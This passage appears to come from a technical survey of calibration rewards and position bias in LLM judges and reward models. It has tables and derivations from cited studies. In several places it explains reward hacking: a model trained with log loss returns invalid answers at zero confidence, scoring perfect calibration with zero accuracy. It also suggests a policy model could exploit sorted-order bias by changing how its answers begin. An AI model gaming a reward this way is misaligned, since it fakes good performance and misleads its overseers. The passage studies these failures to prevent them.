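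| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under log loss, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success scores −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0. Deliberately answering wrongly therefore scores better on average whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

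The proof compares the penalty for a right answer with the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence. As q rises, the expected reward for an honest answer changes at a rate equal to the reward for correctness, minus the penalty if the answer is right, plus the penalty if it is wrong. For the Brier loss, the penalties are (1 − q)² and q², and their difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the correctness reward of 1. For log loss, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness can outweigh it at every q.

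Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also return an invalid answer. With the Brier loss, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With log loss, it learned to return invalid answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy was 0, but its ECE and Brier score were also 0, the best possible value for both.

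On real questions, the Brier version improved calibration with little change in accuracy. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, it reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was almost unchanged. On six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training questions, the ECE was still 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness.

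Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the largest safe weight for the Brier loss equals the weight of the correctness reward. At twice that weight, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected reward of q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is between 0 and 1/2. Log loss becomes safe at a small weight if the model can't state extreme confidence. For example, a weight of about 0.19 works if confidence is limited to between 1/203 and 202/203.

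They tested these limits on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5, using a version of HotpotQA with some source texts removed and a mathematics dataset called DeepMath. The figures are the share of correct answers:

| Added to the correctness reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier loss, weight 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
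| Brier loss, weight 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log loss, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Log loss, weight 1 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The unsafe rewards lowered accuracy proportionally more on the hard questions, as expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. The harm also depends on the data. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, a Brier weight of 2 lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

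A reward that gives no incentive to answer wrongly can still train a model badly. Tan and colleagues designed such a reward, a hybrid that behaves like the Brier loss at low confidence and like log loss near certainty. Training with it lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions to 33.1%.

An ordinary preference model can't exploit log loss in this way, because the annotators' votes are fixed and its prediction doesn't affect them. An LLM judge trained by reinforcement learning could. Suppose it gives a verdict and a confidence, its reward for correctness depends on whether the verdict matches a vote, and an invalid verdict counts as wrong. On a pair where 60% of people prefer A, choosing A with a confidence of 0.6 earns −0.07 on average with log loss, which is worse than the 0 earned by an invalid verdict with zero confidence. With the Brier loss, the honest verdict earns 0.36 on average.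 Log loss would still favour an honest verdict on a 70% pair, so the judge would learn to avoid only the closest comparisons.

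## Keeping predictions consistent when the answers are swapped

Unlike a model that scores each answer separately, a model that reads both answers together can change its predicted probability that answer A wins when the answers are swapped. Suppose it predicts 0.90 when A comes first and 0.50 when A comes second. If 70% of annotators prefer A, both predictions are wrong. Training with a proper loss doesn't guarantee that the two predictions will agree, and fitting a temperature can't make them agree.

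### Where position bias comes from

Most language models process text from left to right, so a joint reader can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes each token's position in the input. Zhang and colleagues say these two features make a joint reader's output depend on the order of the answers.

The score gaps for the two orders show how much comes from position. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, they split into

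content part: a = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2

position part: b = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2

The gap is a + b when A comes first and −a + b when B comes first, so swap symmetry requires b to be zero. Suppose the position bias b is 0.5. For a pair with a = 0.85, the model gives A a probability of 0.79 when A comes first and 0.59 when it comes second, so it favours A both times. If a is only 0.2, the model favours whichever answer comes first. The same bias therefore changes more verdicts when the answers are close in quality.

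Training data can create this bias in a model that had none. If a developer trains a joint reader on a file that always lists the winner first, every target is 1. The model can then bring its loss close to zero by adding a large constant to every score gap, without using the content of the answers. Such a model would score 100% on test data in the same format and 0% if someone reversed the pairs.

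A milder imbalance has a milder effect. Suppose the file lists the winner first with probability w, whatever the answers contain. A row with A in first place can arise because A won and the file put the winner first, or because B won and the file put the winner second. Among these rows, the odds that A won are

q/(1 − q) × w/(1 − w)

Cross-entropy and the Brier loss both have their minimum at the corresponding probability. For the 70% pair, this gives:

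| Share of rows with the winner first | Probability for A when A is first | Probability for B when B is first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.87 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

These probabilities are correct for the file, so a proper loss does not discourage them. In the split above, the imbalance makes b equal to ln(w/(1 − w)), which is 1.39 when w is 80%. A separate scorer avoids the problem because its position part is always zero.

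Human votes can carry order effects too. Suppose 78% of annotators choose A when they see it first and 62% when they see it second. If the data keeps the order that annotators saw, a model that reads both responses together learns to predict 0.78 and 0.62. Both predictions are calibrated for votes cast in that order, but they break swap symmetry. If half the annotators saw each order and the developer then shuffles the two responses within each row, both predictions move to 0.70. But if every annotator saw A first, the same shuffling makes the model predict 0.78 in both orders instead of 0.70, so the order has to be randomized when the votes are collected.

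It is hard to tell from repeated judgments how strongly answer order affects people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an inconsistency of 0.332 for human evaluators on complex tasks, meaning that about a third of verdicts did not reverse when the answers were swapped. This measure also counts random changes of mind, so someone who ignores order but picks the same answer only 79% of the time would contradict themselves on 33% of pairs.

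### How large the effect is in recent judges

One way to measure position bias is to reverse every pair in a benchmark and compare accuracy in the two orders. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for several judges. On PPE-IFEval, a test of whether answers follow instructions, the 7-billion-parameter judge RRM-7B scored 75.8 in one order and 29.6 in the other. With the order chosen at random for each pair, it scored 51.0, about what guessing would give. On IFBench, another instruction-following test, it scored 74.2 and 30.2 in the two orders. Two versions of RM-R1, a different 7-billion-parameter judge, varied much less, by up to 12 points on any one benchmark.

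Such a comparison can miss the bias completely. Let a₁ be a judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first and a₂ its accuracy when the better answer comes second. If a share w of the benchmark lists the better answer first, reversing every pair changes the accuracy by

(2w − 1)(a₁ − a₂)

When w is one half, the change is zero no matter how biased the judge is. The large change for RRM-7B therefore also indicates that the benchmark lists most of its better answers in the same position.

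Counting how often a judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped can reveal bias that comparing its accuracy in each order would miss. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs with a known right answer. Its verdict changed on 44.1% of the pairs when the answers were swapped, even though its accuracy was nearly the same in both orders (54.7% and 54.1%).

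Feng and colleagues found even higher rates in some models. On 1,120 pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was inconsistent 25.3% of the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct 44.4% and Llama3-8B-Instruct 76.2%. The judges could also declare a tie, and a tie in only one of the two orders counted as inconsistent. A judge choosing at random among the three verdicts would be inconsistent 67% of the time, so random guessing alone can't explain Llama3-8B-Instruct's result. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of 2025, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where all the answers came from the same model.

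That fits the earlier calculation, in which position decides the close pairs. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across 11 judges, which were much less consistent on a difficult reasoning benchmark than on three easier ones.

For a model that returns probabilities, the difference p₁ − p₂ measures consistency better than a count of changed verdicts. Here p₁ is the probability for A when A comes first, and p₂ is the probability for A when A comes second, which is 1 minus the model's output for (B, A). In a count of changed verdicts, values of 0.99 and 0.51 are consistent because both favour A, while 0.51 and 0.49 are a changed verdict. Computing the difference requires no human votes.

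### Random order and swapped copies

The simplest remedy is to put each training pair in a random order, so that the winner comes first half the time. A constant preference for one position then raises the loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would be enough, since the target for A would be q in either position. In real datasets, each comparison appears in only one order, so the model has to infer the other from similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues say that random shuffling reduces the problem but leaves the output "highly asymmetric".

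Xu, Liu and colleagues credit random order with much of the stability of their own judge, Rubric-ARM. Its accuracy varied by an average of 1.3 points across the original, reversed and random orders, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. This comparison can't isolate the effect of random order, because the judges also differ in their starting models, data and training methods. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge of the same kind trained without reinforcement learning, already varied by only 2.5 points.

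A developer can also include every pair in both orders, reversing the label in the swapped copy. This does nothing for a separate scorer. If the original row has gap z and label y, the copy has gap −z and label 1 − y. Its cross-entropy is

−[(1 − y) ln σ(−z) + y ln(1 − σ(−z))]

Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), this equals

−[y ln σ(z) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(z))]

which is the loss on the original row. At p = 0.7, a vote for A has a loss of 0.36. In the copy, A comes second, the model gives the first answer 0.3, and the loss is again −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The Brier loss is also unchanged, because (1 − p) − (1 − y) is just −(p − y). Averaging over the doubled file therefore gives the same loss and the same gradient as before.

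The copies can still cause the overconfidence described earlier, because one pass over the doubled file trains the scorer on every vote twice, the same as training for a second epoch.

For a joint reader, the swapped copy is a different text, so it adds a constraint: the loss now penalises errors in both p₁ and p₂. But those errors are measured against the votes, not against q. A joint reader that memorises a single vote for A in both orders predicts 1 both times, which is perfectly consistent but badly overconfident.

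Whitehouse and colleagues compared several of these remedies on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs, each with one answer designed or known to be worse. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning and then give a verdict. The table shows how often each version was right in both orders and how often its verdict changed:

| Training | PPE Correctness, right in both | PPE Correctness, changed | JudgeBench, right in both | JudgeBench, changed |
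|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, with consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On JudgeBench, training on both answer orders reduced how often the model changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, but it didn't on the much larger PPE Correctness. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the improvement is about 18 pairs. Increasing the model's size helped more, and a 70-billion-parameter version trained on both orders changed its verdict on 21.9% of the PPE pairs.

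### Penalties and rewards for consistency

Training on both orders still treats the two copies as separate examples. A consistency penalty links them. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained a joint reader at ByteDance on 261,760 human comparisons. The model answers "yes" or "no" to whether one answer is better than the other. Both orders of each pair go into the same batch, and the loss is

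cross-entropy + 0.1 × average of (p₁ − p₂)²

Unlike an entropy penalty, this added term doesn't move the minimum away from q, because it is zero when both predictions equal q. It is also zero when the model always predicts 0.5, so only the cross-entropy trains the model to tell answers apart.

At this weight the penalty is weak. Suppose the model's predictions for A on the 70% pair are 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other. If the cross-entropy for each order counts in full, its gradients with respect to the two score gaps, written from A's side, are +0.20 and −0.20. The penalty adds about +0.007 and −0.02, or 4% and 10% as much. If the predictions are even further apart, at 0.99 and 0.01, the cross-entropy gradients are +0.29 and −0.69, and the penalty adds only 0.002 to the size of each because, like the Brier loss, it has almost no gradient when the model is confident. Most of the correction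 probably comes from training on both orders. Xu, Zuo and colleagues deliberately kept the weight small to preserve some difference between positions, and they didn't report a version without the penalty.

They didn't apply the penalty to pairs of answers that nobody has voted on, but a developer could, because it contains no label.

Judges that write out their reasoning usually learn from a reward for the final verdict. In the last row of the table above, the judge earned 1 only if it was right in both orders. Consider three judges that know nothing about which answer is better:

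| Judge | Average reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if both are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each order | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Picks one answer at random and keeps to it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ordinary reward doesn't favour any of these over the others, while the consistency reward favours choosing the same answer in both orders. In the experiment, adding the consistency reward lowered the rate of changed verdicts on PPE Correctness from 36.8% to 28.7%. It didn't improve accuracy in a single order, which was 58.4% and 58.2% with the consistency reward and 59.2% and 58.4% without it.

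This reward also doesn't encourage calibration. Suppose the recorded vote favours A with probability 0.7. A judge that always chooses A, in both orders, receives an average reward of 0.7. One that chooses A 70% of the time, independently in each order, receives 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 0.37. Training therefore pushes the judge to always choose A. If a developer then samples many verdicts and uses the share for A as a probability, the estimate will be close to 1.

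J4R uses a different method, based on a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each input, GRPO samples a group of verdicts and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. This fails for a judge that always picks the first answer. If A is the better answer, the judge's verdicts are all right when A comes first and all wrong when B does. Every verdict's reward then equals its group's average, so the judge learns nothing from either group.

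Xu, Zhou and colleagues put both orders in one group, with 16 verdicts from each. In this example, the average is then one half, so training reinforces the 16 right verdicts and discourages the 16 wrong ones. Each verdict's final weight is the sum of this joint comparison and the usual comparison within its own order.

They tested the method on CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, with about 10,000 training pairs on mathematics and logical reading. "Right" again means right in both orders, and "consistent" means choosing the same answer in both:

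| Training | JudgeBench, right | JudgeBench, consistent | ReasoningJudgeBench, right | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| One order per pair, balanced | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Swapped copies, same number of updates | 51.1% | 76.0% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Swapped copies, twice the training | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Joint comparison only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
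| Joint and separate comparisons (J4R) | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

J4R is clearly the most consistent, and it takes no longer to train than the balanced version. The joint comparison has almost no benefit without the comparison within each order.

Most of the 7-point gains in the table come from J4R giving consistent verdicts more often when the answers are swapped. If every verdict is valid, a judge that is inconsistent on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is therefore the share of pairs it gets right in both, plus half the share on which it is inconsistent. By this measure, J4R raised accuracy from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench.

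A similar idea works for judges of images. In *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), a judge of answers containing text and pictures chose answer A about twice as often as answer B during training, although the labels were balanced. The researchers added a reward for reversing the preference when the answers were swapped. To save computation, they kept most of the judge's written reasoning, exchanged the labels in it and had the judge rewrite only the final evaluation and scores. The choices then split almost evenly, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than a low rate of changed verdicts, because a judge could favour the first answer on half its pairs and the second on the rest.

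### Averaging the two orders

A developer can also leave the model as it is and run it in both orders. The final prediction for A is the mean

m = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

Swapping the answers changes m to 1 − m, so swap symmetry holds exactly, and two identical answers always get 0.5. Each comparison now takes two passes through the model.

The Brier loss shows what the second pass gains. Let d be half the difference between the orders, (p₁ − p₂)/2, so that p₁ = m + d and p₂ = m − d. The average squared distance from q over the two orders is

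½(m − q + d)² + ½(m − q − d)² = (m − q)² + d²

The cross terms cancel. The first term on the right is the error of the averaged prediction, and the second is the error caused by depending on order. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 with q = 0.7, the mean is 0.7 and d is 0.2. The left side is ½(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04 and the right side is 0 + 0.04, so all of the avoidable error comes from order, and averaging removes it.

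With disagreement among annotators included, averaging lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.21. A model that always answers 0.5 also has a loss of 0.25 on this pair, so before averaging, this joint reader does no better than a model that ignores the answers. The order term doesn't contain q, so a developer can use unlabelled pairs to calculate how much averaging will lower the Brier loss.

Cross-entropy has no such tidy split, but it is convex in the probability, so the loss at the midpoint of two predictions is never higher than the average of the two losses:

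−ln m ≤ ½(−ln p₁ − ln p₂)

The same inequality holds for 1 − m, so it also holds for the sum of the two weighted by q and 1 − q. In the example, the losses at 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.764 and 0.693, which average 0.729, while the loss at the average prediction, 0.7, is 0.611.

This guarantee compares m with the average of the two orders, so the better order can still do better than m. If the predictions are 0.7 and 0.3 and 0.7 is correct, the mean of 0.5 is worse. Averaging is still useful because the developer usually doesn't know which order to trust.

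Averaging the score gaps also gives exact symmetry, but it turns 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.75, as shown earlier. Cross-entropy is also convex in the gap, so averaging the gaps can't raise the average cross-entropy, but it can raise the average Brier loss. If the vote is for A and the model gives A probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50 in the two orders, the average Brier loss is 0.62. Averaging the gaps gives a prediction of 0.09 and raises the loss to 0.83, while averaging the probabilities lowers it to 0.56.

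In Xu, Zuo and colleagues' tests, averaging the probabilities gave a small gain in accuracy. On comparisons similar to the training data, the joint reader was 68.3% accurate in one order, 68.4% in the other and 69.5% after averaging. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 74.4%, 70.5% and 74.4%, so averaging only matched the better order. A separate scorer reached 65.8% and 70.9% on these two sets. On RewardBench, where the two kinds of model did about equally well, the joint reader's accuracy was 89.5% in one order, 90.2% in the other and 91.0% after averaging.

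Averaging verdicts instead of probabilities loses most of the information. Xu, Liu and colleagues show their judge each pair in both orders and reward an answer by the share of orders in which the judge prefers it, so the reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer that 70% of people prefer gets a reward of 1 if the judge favours it both times. In another form of training, they keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree, which probably removes many of the close comparisons.

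Consistency doesn't imply calibration, even with averaged probabilities. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.95 for the 70% pair average to 0.97, which respects swap symmetry and is still far too high. More surprisingly, averaging can spoil predictions that were calibrated. Suppose the model picks up one clue when A comes first and a different clue when B does. Four kinds of pair are equally common:

| True share for A | p₁ | p₂ | Mean |
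|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The predictions from each order are calibrated on their own. For example, when p₁ is 0.7, the true shares are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. But when the mean of the two predictions is 0.7, the true share is always 0.9, so the averaged model is underconfident and its expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.1. Averaging still improves the predictions. Their average squared distance from the true share falls from 0.04 to 0.02, because some pairs that had the same prediction in a single order now have different ones.

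A temperature of 0.39 restores all the correct probabilities in this example. The developer has to fit the temperature to the averaged predictions, because the best temperature for either order alone is 1.

### Models that are symmetric by design

A model that scores each answer separately gives the same verdict in either order without extra passes, but it can produce ties if it writes its scores as text. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained their 8-billion-parameter model this way, using the same pairs and scores from 0 to 10. It was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness and tied on 9.4%, while the best model of that size that judged both answers together was right in both orders on 43.9%. On JudgeBench, the separate scorer was right on 57.7%, and the best joint judge was right in both orders on 45.4%.

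Much of that lead comes from the strict standard for the joint judge. If ties count as half right, as if broken by a coin toss, the separate scorer's accuracy on PPE Correctness is 58.5%, and the joint judge's average over the two orders is 58.3%. On JudgeBench, the separate scorer still leads by about 3 points, or 11 pairs. At 70 billion parameters, the joint judge is slightly ahead on both benchmarks by this measure.

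The model with several numbers per answer that Zhang and colleagues used for cyclic preferences also keeps swap symmetry. In the simplest version of this General Preference Model, answer A has the numbers (a₁, a₂), answer B has (b₁, b₂), and the score gap is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score, as swap symmetry requires. This property is called skew-symmetry. For example, comparing (1, 0.5) with (0.2, 0.95) gives a score of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and a probability of 0.70, while the reverse order gives −0.85 and 0.30. Comparing an answer with itself gives a score of a₁a₂ − a₂a₁ = 0 and a probability of 0.5.

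If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. When both numbers can vary, the gap depends on the angle between the two answers, drawn as arrows from the origin. Arrows can be spaced around a full circle, so the model can represent preferences that form a cycle. Three arrows of length 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, give a probability of 0.70 for every comparison in the earlier cycle.

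When each answer has a longer list of numbers, the model adds up several such terms and weights each one according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough numbers per answer, this form can reproduce any set of score gaps that respects swap symmetry. The model still processes each answer only once.

On RewardBench, the model raised the score from 74.9 to 82.3 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B-it and from 90.6 to 91.9 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the best results from four list sizes, selected using their RewardBench scores. The gains can't come from better symmetry, because the Bradley-Terry baseline was already symmetric. The experiment measured accuracy but not calibration. Because the model processes the answers separately, it lacks the direct comparison that makes models that read both answers together attractive.

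### Sorting the answers

If a model reads both answers together, a developer can get exactly consistent predictions in a single pass by always presenting the same two answers in the same order. Geuter and colleagues tested the decision models whose losses they had compared by reversing the options. After training, their 4-billion-parameter model still changed its answer on about 6% of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

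The first attempt to remove the dependence on order changed how the model processed the options. The model encoded the situation and question once, then each option in its own segment. All segments had the same position numbers, and the calculations for one option could not draw on those for another. The model gave each option a score, much like a separate scorer. Variants let the options interact in an extra layer, used clearer wording, or listed all the options once in the shared text.

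A simpler alternative keeps the ordinary prompt, with its lettered options, and sorts the options by their text. The results cover seven public decision datasets, and the calibration error is measured after fitting a temperature:

| Version | Runs | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options, order as given | 2 | 85.4% | 0.096 |
| Sorted when testing | 1 | 86.3% | 0.096 |
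| Sorted in training and testing | 2 | 84.9% | 0.089 |
| Separate segments | 1 | 83.4% | 0.092 |
| Separate segments, extra layer | 1 | 83.1% | 0.102 |
| Separate segments, clearer wording | 1 | 83.0% | 0.083 |
| Separate segments, clearer wording and shared list | 1 | 84.8% | 0.087 |

None of the new encodings clearly helped. Their accuracy was 0.6 to 2.4 points lower than with lettered options, but the margins of error were over 3 points. The drops were largest on two datasets where the options have to be compared, which fits the idea that processing them separately loses information. Sorting the options made the predictions exactly independent of the input order without measurably changing accuracy. The change was +1.0 ± 3.5 points with sorting only in testing and −0.4 ± 2.9 with sorting in training as well. Most of these questions have short options and one right answer, so the result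 may not apply to long chatbot answers.

Sorting works because the model receives the same text whichever way the user enters the options. It doesn't change how the model treats the first position. For the joint reader that gives A 0.9 in first place and 0.5 in second, sorting simply selects one of these predictions:

| Method | Probability for A | Consistent | Average squared distance from q |
|---|---|---|---|
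| Order as given | 0.9 or 0.5 | No | 0.04 |
| Sorted by text | 0.9 if A sorts first, otherwise 0.5 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Average of both orders | 0.7 | Yes | 0 |

Sorting the answers alphabetically reduces the measured inconsistency to zero, but the d² term stays in the loss. The preference for the first position becomes a preference for answers that come early in the alphabet. This could matter for chatbots, because a refusal that begins "I'm sorry" sorts before a helpful answer that begins "Sure". If the model favours the first position, sorting would give refusals a small, consistent advantage, and a language model trained on these predictions could learn to exploit that advantage by changing how its answers begin.

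Training on sorted pairs would reduce the bias, because the loss would then penalise errors in the order used for prediction. Sorting by a hash of each text would also keep the order fixed, without making it depend on the opening words. However, each prediction would still come from a single order, so its position error would remain.
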